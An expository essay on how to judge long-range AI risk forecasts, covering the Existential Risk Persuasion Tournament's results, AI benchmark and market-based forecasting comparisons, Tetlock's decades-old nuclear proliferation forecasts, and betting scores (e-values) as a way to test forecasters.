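The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other subjects, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100. Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The organizers gave prizes for accuracy and for good reasons. On questions about years after 2030, they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, since they could not wait for the answers.

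Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament held in the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce estimates everyone could accept. On AI, that did not happen. The table shows the median forecasts for catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

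| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2030, the experts' extinction estimate was 200 times the superforecasters', the largest ratio for any date. Those forecasts resolve in four years, but if humanity survives, as both groups expect, the result will favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002. The experts' extinction estimates are also medians of just 29 people.

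Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much, although the organizers paid people to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they did not risk being embarrassed by the result soon. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

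Some participants blame the format. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast and forgetting the reasoning by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%), so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the topic.

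The disagreement had less effect on how the groups would allocate resources. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 more researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the forecasts and reports gaps in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores varied. This puts prices, benchmark scores and yes-or-no questions on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 84% of participants.

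Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, even when the experts answered questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. These results are a reason to prefer either group's judgment to the public's on questions like these, but not to prefer superforecasters to experts.

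Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. This limits what a good score can show. The no-change rule would give every catastrophe in the XPT a probability of zero for every date, and its success on the 38 questions does not show that extinction is impossible. A cautious forecaster who did well for the same reason deserves little more credit than the rule on extinction risk.

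Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, which is a good reason to use a group's median instead of one person's number. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence was weak, and did not beat the trend rule. Using medians doesn't help with the dispute over AI, because the two medians disagree.

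Equal overall scores also hide opposite errors. Both groups expected clean technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. On AI, the experts were closer. Someone who expected technology to move fast would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones, and the overall score would not show either result.

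### The four AI results

The institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. For the olympiad, the groups forecast whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

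| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio in favor of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts gave the higher probability every time. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which is strong evidence. But all four depended largely on language models improving much faster after 2022 than most people expected. Counting that as a single surprise gives a ratio of between two and four. The experts were not accurate either, giving the olympiad result less than one chance in ten.

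The two groups disagree more about what powerful AI would do than about how soon it will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even if the four results fully convinced a superforecaster that such AI is coming, the group's answers imply an estimate of half what the experts gave without that assumption. Benchmark scores have little bearing on the remaining disagreement.

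### What a correlation near zero can mean

The institute then checked whether more accurate forecasters gave different long-run risk estimates. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

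The XPT data are evidence against a strong link, in either direction, between short-run accuracy and concern about AI risk. If nearly all of the best short-run forecasters had dismissed AI risk, or nearly all had feared it, the correlation would probably have been visible. People on both sides had claimed such a link. A commenter on the 2023 announcement noted that several forecasters with excellent records, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster did, but admitted that the sample was small and that the people in it knew one another's views.

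A moderate link between skill and risk beliefs could still exist, because luck weakens correlations. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores, which is plausible with 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, because the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation that skill explains. Among 169 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.15 to count as significant by the usual standard, so a study of this size would miss the link about half the time. Superforecasters are also a narrow group, since all of them had already shown skill, which makes a link harder to detect.

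Even a clear correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100. Concluding that they are right would still require assuming that their skill extends to events that have never happened, and nobody can test that assumption with the 38 questions. The most and least worried participants had also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so no outcome on those indicators could favor either group by much. Researchers have since looked for near-term questions on which the two groups differ.

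The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. The institute plans to compare accuracy over two, eight and 28 years, which would directly test whether forecasting skill lasts, at least for the kinds of events that do happen.

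### One-year forecasts by people who expect AI soon

The AI Digest survey, which supplied some of the calibration evidence in the last section, had a different group of forecasters. Most of the 421 came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Around the start of 2025, they answered questions about the end of that year. Many also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

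| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
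| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench, where some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill, and others didn't extend the existing trend. On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that calibration requires. But the roughly 900 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so one surprising year could have made almost everyone look overconfident.

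Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which used an August figure for OpenAI and so listed the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but the companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold.

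The OpenAI danger rating that most surprised forecasters in the survey was the one for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Under OpenAI's framework, a model could move from medium to high either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many forecasters argued, probably correctly, that models would not invent new threats, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that models would help novices, which they later did.

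Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), so one year of good benchmark forecasts gives almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

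Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree largely about what benchmark scores mean. Erdil could predict the same rise in scores as Lifland but see it as much less progress toward AGI. A grader would need questions about what AI does in the economy to decide between them, and the survey included only one, about revenue. Revenue was higher than even this crowd expected.

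### LEAP's record so far

LEAP may eventually provide better evidence, because one panel regularly answers new questions and the institute can follow the same people for years. No general scorecard of its forecasts seems to have appeared yet. A few outcomes are already known, such as the LiveCodeBench Pro result, which was more than double the experts' forecast.

A more famous outcome shows how the wording of a question can protect a forecast from a bad score. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or help substantially in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published its solution about a year later. If the institute counts it, the forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16 and log score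 of −0.51. But the experts almost certainly did not expect a solution so soon. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years from 2026 to 2040 would have given 2026 a 4% chance, for a log score of −3.2.

The median also hides how much the experts' forecasts varied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of this variation to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. Some panel members must have done much better on the prize question than the median did, and only individual scores could show whether those people also hold distinctive views about catastrophe.

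LEAP's question about the length of software tasks that AI can complete by the end of 2026 resolves within weeks. It is unlikely to provide much evidence about whether to trust experts or superforecasters more, because their medians were almost the same. If the final figure is far higher than both medians, both groups will have been wrong by nearly the same amount.

### AI forecasters and the market price

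AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, which could ease the shortage of resolved forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps adding questions about the future, so that a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts.

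In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found parity between AI systems and superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events.

Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that a high score on a market question may reflect very little judgment, because the forecasters, including the superforecasters, could see the market's price when they answered. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for 527 tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and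 a little more accurate than the price they had seen. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries would have scored at least as well by copying it.

The institute's baseline models scored much higher with the market price than without it. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

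Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median are the most likely exceptions. Tested alone, each beat the market by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus thinks this test is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. However, the superforecasters' result comes from 57 questions answered on one day in July 2024. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from them in the fall of 2026.

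*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that AI forecasters in Metaculus's contests did better than the public but worse than the best humans, though the professionals' lead had almost disappeared by the summer. The contest questions are short-term, and most come with a market price or a data series to start from. A forecaster who is good at adjusting a sensible starting number may have no special skill on a question like extinction by 2100, where no such number exists.

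### Forecasts that had 25 years to resolve

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a rare set of old forecasts that stated probabilities, had clear criteria and looked decades ahead. Tetlock collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, as a sideline to his larger study of political judgment. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters were specialists in nuclear proliferation.

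The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and everyone else's was 0.057. On the 25-year questions alone, the specialists scored about 0.05, while a forecast that no country would change its status would have scored 0.12. Unlike the XPT's participants, the specialists clearly beat the no-change rule. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise brought no advantage.

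The average penalty rose by about 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions. Some of that increase comes from the questions, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which moves the base rate closer to 50% and raises the uncertainty part of the Brier score. A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used a measure that depends only on how well forecasters rank the cases. It is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

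| Subject and forecasters | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the nuclear specialists kept almost all of their advantage over 25 years. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did test weapons, average chances of 71% to 75%, while the other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. This is the best evidence that an early advantage in a subject can last for decades.

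The evidence comes from very few events. The only five-year forecast of a nuclear test that came true was the 1997 survey's forecast for Pakistan, and all five of the 25-year successes concern the same three countries. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and time limit as separate cases, although Pakistan's 1998 test settles several of them. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of testing a weapon, and it did not test one. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked fairly easy questions about a calm period of history.

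The contrast between the nuclear and border questions may matter more for AI than the scores do. Commenting on the study, Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders can't easily see. A country needs particular materials and a motive to build a bomb, and specialists in 1997 could check who had them, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. Some AI forecasts, such as those about computing power, may resemble the nuclear questions. But experts do not agree on the steps necessary for AI to cause human extinction, and there is no past case to check them against.

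The study also included an event that had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better record at 10 and 25 years. At 50 and 100 years the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't change the estimate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the groups' long-run forecasts were far apart, but the groups were equally accurate on short-run questions, so their accuracy doesn't show which long-run forecast to trust.

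Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists had the better record, but the same 10- and 25-year forecasts would then have given them an average log penalty of 3.21, worse than the 2.63 for everyone else.

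## Betting scores as a test of a forecaster

Anyone who doubts a forecast can bet against it and see whether they make money. The statistician Glenn Shafer proposes testing all kinds of probability claims this way, and calls the factor by which the bettor multiplies their stake a betting score. Other statisticians call it an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratios in the earlier comparisons of forecasters are betting scores. Treating them as bets adds a limit on how often luck alone can produce a large score, and the limit holds no matter when the grader stops checking.

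### Betting at the forecaster's own odds

A forecaster who states a probability also sets odds. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if this happens costs 2.3 cents, and one that pays $1 if it does not costs 97.7 cents. A skeptic starts with $1 and splits it between the two tickets before anyone knows the result.

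Suppose the skeptic trusts the experts, who gave 8.6%, and so spends 8.6 cents on yes and 91.4 cents on no. The 8.6 cents buys 3.74 yes tickets, so when AI reached the gold-medal level in July 2025, the dollar became $3.74. If it had not, the skeptic would have had 94 cents left. If the superforecasters' 2.3% was correct, the skeptic's expected total was exactly $1, however the skeptic split the dollar. So a skeptic can't expect to profit from a forecaster who is right, and a large profit means the forecaster was wrong or the skeptic was lucky.

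If the forecaster gives the event probability p and the skeptic spends a share q of the stake on yes and the rest on no, the stake is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio between the two probabilities. Every split corresponds to some rival probability, even if the skeptic chose it on a whim. Keeping the dollar is the same as splitting it 2.3 to 97.7, which returns $1 whatever happens. Spending it all on yes is betting as if the event were certain, which would have returned $43 in this case and nothing if the event had not happened.

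An ordinary significance test is an all-or-nothing bet of this sort. At the 5% level, the skeptic bets everything on a set of outcomes with a 5% chance under the hypothesis, and turns each $1 into either $20 or nothing. Splitting the stake across different outcomes gives a graded result. The amount of money doesn't matter because the score is a ratio, and play money works as well as real money.

### Why a skeptic should bet what they believe

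The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is the difference between two log scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if a gambler splits their money across the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the logarithm of their bank's growth factor equals their log score minus the bookmaker's. On the olympiad question, the experts' log score was −2.45 and the superforecasters' was −3.77. The difference is 1.32, the logarithm of 3.74, so a gambler using the experts' probabilities would have multiplied their money by 3.74 against a bookmaker using the superforecasters'.

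A skeptic who wanted the highest average return from a single bet would put the whole dollar on one outcome instead of splitting it. If they believed the experts' 8.6%, they would bet it all on yes, which returns $3.74 on average but leaves them with nothing 91.4% of the time. After a few such bets they would almost certainly be broke. In 1956, John Kelly suggested maximizing the average logarithm of wealth instead. Each bet multiplies the bettor's money by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add up, so their average determines how fast the money grows over many bets.

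A skeptic who believes q and bets a share f of their stake on yes and the rest on no has an expected log wealth of q ln(f/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)). The terms in the forecaster's p don't depend on f, so the best f is the one that maximizes q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). This is the expected log score of someone who believes q and reports f, and it is highest when f = q. Kelly's bettor therefore splits the stake according to their beliefs for the same reason that the log score rewards honest reports.

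*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) interprets the log score as long-run growth in wealth, measured in bits, where gaining one bit doubles the money and losing one halves it. The log score's unlimited penalty corresponds to a bettor putting nothing on the outcome that happens, which loses them everything and leaves them unable to bet again.

Expected log growth also measures in advance how much a question can reveal. If the experts' 8.6% was right, a skeptic betting on it against 2.3% had an expected log growth of 0.052, a typical gain of about 5%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the number of questions needed to reach a given multiple is roughly the logarithm of that multiple divided by the expected log growth per question. For someone betting on 3% against 0.38%, the expected log growth is 0.036 per question if 3% is right. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a twentyfold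 gain takes about 83 questions, the figure given earlier for independent disasters.

If the XPT's four AI results are treated as yes-or-no questions and the experts' probabilities were right, the average growth was 0.10, so about 29 independent questions like them would be enough to separate the two groups. Benchmark questions can therefore do this almost three times as fast as catastrophe questions, though they test a different kind of judgment.

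### Carrying the stake from one question to the next

When one question resolves, the skeptic can bet all the proceeds on the next, so the betting scores multiply. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists the probabilities that several forecasters gave the Washington Nationals of winning each game of baseball's 2019 World Series, before it was played. The table shows what happens to $1 bet against the Las Vegas odds, first using the probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight and then using those of an imaginary Nationals fan.

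| Game | Nationals won | Vegas | FiveThirtyEight | Stake after game | Fan | Stake after game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 34.9% | 37.9% | $1.09 | 70% | $2.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 37.7% | 41.0% | $1.18 | 70% | $3.72 |
| 3 | No | 41.0% | 52.7% | $0.95 | 80% | $1.26 |
| 4 | No | 50.7% | 58.7% | $0.79 | 70% | $0.77 |
| 5 | No | 33.7% | 37.3% | $0.75 | 60% | $0.46 |
| 6 | Yes | 37.4% | 40.5% | $0.81 | 60% | $0.74 |
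| 7 | Yes | 43.1% | 48.5% | $0.91 | 70% | $1.21 |

Seven games give slight evidence for Vegas over FiveThirtyEight. The fan's team won the series, but the fan made only 21 cents. The fan could have stopped after the second game and reported a score of 3.7.

A result proved by Jean Ville in 1939 limits how often anyone can get a large score by choosing when to stop. If the forecaster is right, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. A skeptic who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 is following a betting strategy, and no strategy averages more than $1 against a correct forecaster. If the skeptic reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above $1. Likewise, the stake grows a hundredfold at most 1 time in 100.

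Conventional tests don't protect against the extra false alarms that arise when an evaluator checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are significant. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2022) simulated an evaluator comparing two equally good forecasters on 600 questions, using a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the evaluator also checked after 150, 300 and 450 questions, and stopped if the result was significant, the false alarm rate rose to 12%.

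Researchers can hardly avoid checking long-range AI forecasts repeatedly. The XPT's questions resolve in batches, and researchers are likely to publish a comparison after each one. A skeptic can bet the money left after the first batch on the second, using the early results to decide how to bet. The skeptic can also add questions that nobody had thought of in 2022, as long as the forecaster gives a probability and the skeptic bets before the answer is known.

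Forecasts of dates can be tested the same way, one year at a time. In the earlier example of forecasters A and B, the running likelihood ratio is the amount that one dollar, bet on B's probabilities against A's, would be worth.

### The four AI results as bets

Suppose a skeptic of the superforecasters had bet $1 on each of the four AI questions whose results the Forecasting Research Institute reported, dividing each dollar between the outcomes according to the experts' probabilities, at odds set by the superforecasters' probabilities. The skeptic would have received $2.30 for MATH, $3.47 for MMLU, $2.16 for QuALITY and $3.74 for the olympiad. The product of these payoffs is about 65, more than three times the usual threshold of 20.

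The multiplication is valid only if the superforecasters would have kept the same probability for each result after learning the others. That is unlikely, because the four results largely share a cause. After learning the MATH result, a superforecaster might have raised their MMLU forecast from 7.2% to 40%, and an expert might have raised theirs from 25% to 50%. A bet on MMLU at the revised odds would have multiplied the stake by 1.25, not 3.47.

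Ignoring dependence between events can make a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose four events either all happen or all fail to happen, and the forecaster correctly gives each a 10% chance. A skeptic who bets as if each chance were 25% and multiplies the four scores gets 39 if the events happen and 0.48 if they don't, for an average of 4.3. The product has a 10% chance of exceeding 20, twice the 5% limit that Ville's inequality sets for legitimate bets.

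The skeptic can avoid this problem by dividing the dollar into four 25-cent bets and adding up the proceeds, which gives the average of the four scores, about 2.9. This score is valid however the events are related. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right, each bet would return 25 cents on average, and averages add even for related events, so the total would average one dollar. The drawback is that the final score can never exceed the best of the four.

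Neither number is a formal test unless someone chose the questions and the side to back before the results came in. The 38 resolved questions also covered other measures of AI progress and climate technology, where the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Anyone who picks out the four AI results because they were surprising leaves out the losing bets. If a skeptic had spread the dollar equally over all 38 questions, these four would have guaranteed only 31 cents, and the total would have depended on the other 34. An organizer could prevent this kind of selection by publishing the questions, the rival forecasts and the rule for splitting the stake before any question resolves.

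The benchmark figures may have another flaw. If they are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved, the results set the thresholds, and nobody could have placed those bets in advance. Ratios calculated this way average more than one whenever the rival expects higher scores, even if the forecaster is right. The olympiad question doesn't have this problem, because its threshold was fixed in 2022.

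### Testing whether one forecaster is better

A betting score of 3.74 on the olympiad is evidence that the superforecasters' 2.3% was too low. It is weaker evidence that the experts' 8.6% was the better forecast, because the true chance could have been 4%, which is closer to 2.3%. Henzi and Ziegel designed bets for comparing two forecasts. Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected score, so the superforecasters' forecast was at least as good as the experts' if the true chance was no higher than 5.45%, the midpoint of the two. To test whether the true chance was that low, the skeptic bets at odds of 5.45% instead of 2.3%.

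The table gives both kinds of score for a skeptic who bets the experts' probabilities.

| Result | Against the superforecasters' number being right | Against its being at least as good as the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| MMLU | 3.47 | 1.55 |
| QuALITY | 2.16 | 1.37 |
| Olympiad | 3.74 | 1.58 |
| Average | 2.92 | 1.47 |
| Product | 65 | 4.7 |

Henzi and Ziegel cite a scale on which scores up to 3.2 are poor evidence, 3.2 to 10 substantial and 10 to 32 strong. On that scale, both averages are poor evidence, and even the product in the last column, which ignores the dependence, is only substantial. The halfway point depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score it is 4.8% for the olympiad, which raises the olympiad's betting score from 1.58 to 1.79.

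A skeptic can also restrict the comparison, for example to questions where at least one forecaster gave more than 10%. Every other question then multiplies the betting score by one, as if the skeptic had not bet on it. The condition must depend only on what people knew when they made the forecasts, the same rule that protects calibration records from hindsight.

This method tests the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every question in a series. Rejecting the claim shows only that the other forecaster was better on at least one question. Choe and Ramdas object that few people would believe such a claim about two unrelated forecasters to begin with. Henzi and Ziegel consider the test most suitable for comparing a new forecasting method with an established one.

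A study of rain forecasts at four European airports shows how betting tests and conventional tests can differ. For one-day-ahead forecasts in Brussels, a bet against the claim that a simplified model was always at least as good as the full one multiplied its stake more than a hundredfold. A conventional test of whether the full model was better on average gave p = 0.07, which misses the usual 5% threshold. But the two methods led to the same conclusions in most of the study's comparisons.

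Choe and Ramdas test which of two forecasters is better on average. After each question they calculate a range for the true average difference in scores, and there is at least a 95% chance that every range in the series contains the true difference at that point. They applied this to 25,165 major league baseball games from 2010 to 2019, for which both FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas gave probabilities. From about the 10,000th game, the range favored Las Vegas. The test needed many games because the two forecasters were close, but AI forecasters rarely have even a hundred resolved questions in common.

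The method makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, so events can respond to the forecasts. This matters for AI risk because a government might act on a high estimate. In that case, the comparison is about the chances of harm after the government has acted. The main version requires a score with a fixed range, such as the Brier score, so it can't use the log score.

### Forecasts that overlap

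AI surveys often ask new questions before the old ones resolve. Suppose a panel forecasts every three months what will happen a year later. When it answers in spring, the questions from last summer, fall and winter are still open, so a skeptic can't move the money bet on them into the spring question. Henzi and Ziegel have the skeptic start with four separate 25-cent stakes, one for each season. The spring stake moves from one spring question to the next after the earlier one resolves, and the skeptic adds up the four stakes at the end. This method multiplies the scores within each season and averages the products across seasons.

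The XPT's participants answered all four AI questions in 2022, before any of them resolved, so each question needs its own stake. The combined betting score is the plain average of the four scores, 2.9.

A skeptic who divides the money among several stakes can stop at any time less safely, because some bets are still outstanding and Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the total. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes two fixes. The first averages the highest value each stake has ever reached and divides the result by 2.718 times the natural logarithm of the number of stakes. With four stakes the divisor is 3.8, so the average peak must reach about 75 instead of 20. The second, from Henzi and Ziegel, adjusts the bets themselves, but Grob and colleagues warn that it can require far more evidence than necessary.

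Grob and colleagues also show how to bet against a forecaster without comparing it to a rival. They tested monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made one to twelve months ahead. If the forecasts are calibrated, actual inflation should land equally often in each equally probable part of the forecast distribution, and a skeptic can bet that it won't. The skeptic's stake grew mainly in particular periods. One family of models was overconfident in the United States during the global financial crisis, and again in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic.

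Tests of the whole record often missed these failures, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The pooled Metaculus record that Open Philanthropy examined had the same weakness. A running stake against AI forecasters could show when their forecasts began to fall behind, but AI surveys produce far fewer results to test forecasts against than monthly inflation figures do.

### Betting scores and p-values

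The more familiar measure of evidence is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the hypothesis is true. The reciprocal of a betting score is a valid p-value. The XPT average of 2.9 gives a p-value of 0.34, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the product of 65 gives 0.015.

Converting a p-value into a betting score requires a penalty, because a skeptic could multiply their money by 1/p only by knowing the result in advance. Vovk (2021), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, discusses Shafer's suggested conversion, 1/√p − 1, which turns a p-value of 5% into a score of 3.5 and one of 1% into a score of 9. Converting back and forth loses evidence. A p-value of 0.5% becomes a score of 13.1, whose reciprocal is a p-value of 7.6%, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

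Vovk thinks betting scores and p-values should complement each other. An average of betting scores is still a valid betting score, while an average of p-values is generally not a valid p-value. Separate research teams can also combine their results by continuing one another's bets. The advantages of p-values are that many methods for calculating them already exist and that, for some common problems, they don't depend on which rival hypothesis the tester has in mind. Henzi and Ziegel found that a conventional test was better than betting at detecting a real difference between forecasters when the number of questions was fixed in advance.

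Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, traces the disagreement to one principle, that if someone tosses a coin to choose between two faulty tests, the resulting test must also count as faulty. The e-value is the only standard that satisfies this principle and two less contentious requirements. These are that validity depends only on how often each result occurs, and that the standard agrees with ordinary testing when the error rate is fixed in advance.

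P-values break the rule, as an example from Koning shows. One faulty test gives a p-value of 1% or less twice as often as it should, and another gives 5% or less 8% of the time. The tests are built so that their errors cancel out when a fair coin decides which one to use, which makes the resulting p-value valid. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the reader cares about the test actually used or the whole procedure, including the coin toss. The question matters in practice for AI forecasts, because a reader usually sees only the comparison that someone chose to run.

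Koning also addresses thresholds that people choose after seeing the results. Nobody agreed in 2022 on whether a score of 10 or 100 would settle the dispute between experts and superforecasters. Under ordinary testing, picking the strictest threshold that the data pass is cheating. With a betting score, someone can do this and the ratio of the true error rate to the reported one will still average at most one.

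### What the score depends on

A betting score depends on the rival whose probabilities the skeptic uses. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each of the four results a 50% chance would have averaged 9.1 against the superforecasters, three times the experts' score. Rolling all the money over from one bet to the next would have multiplied it by about 2,000, but would have lost 90% of it if none of the four had happened. A large score counts against the forecaster, but it is poor evidence that the winning bettor's other opinions deserve trust.

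A betting score also measures only relative performance. Assuming the four AI results were independent, the experts' probabilities imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000. The experts did better by a ratio of 65, but the results badly surprised both groups. A low score doesn't show that the forecaster was right, since the skeptic may have chosen a bad bet.

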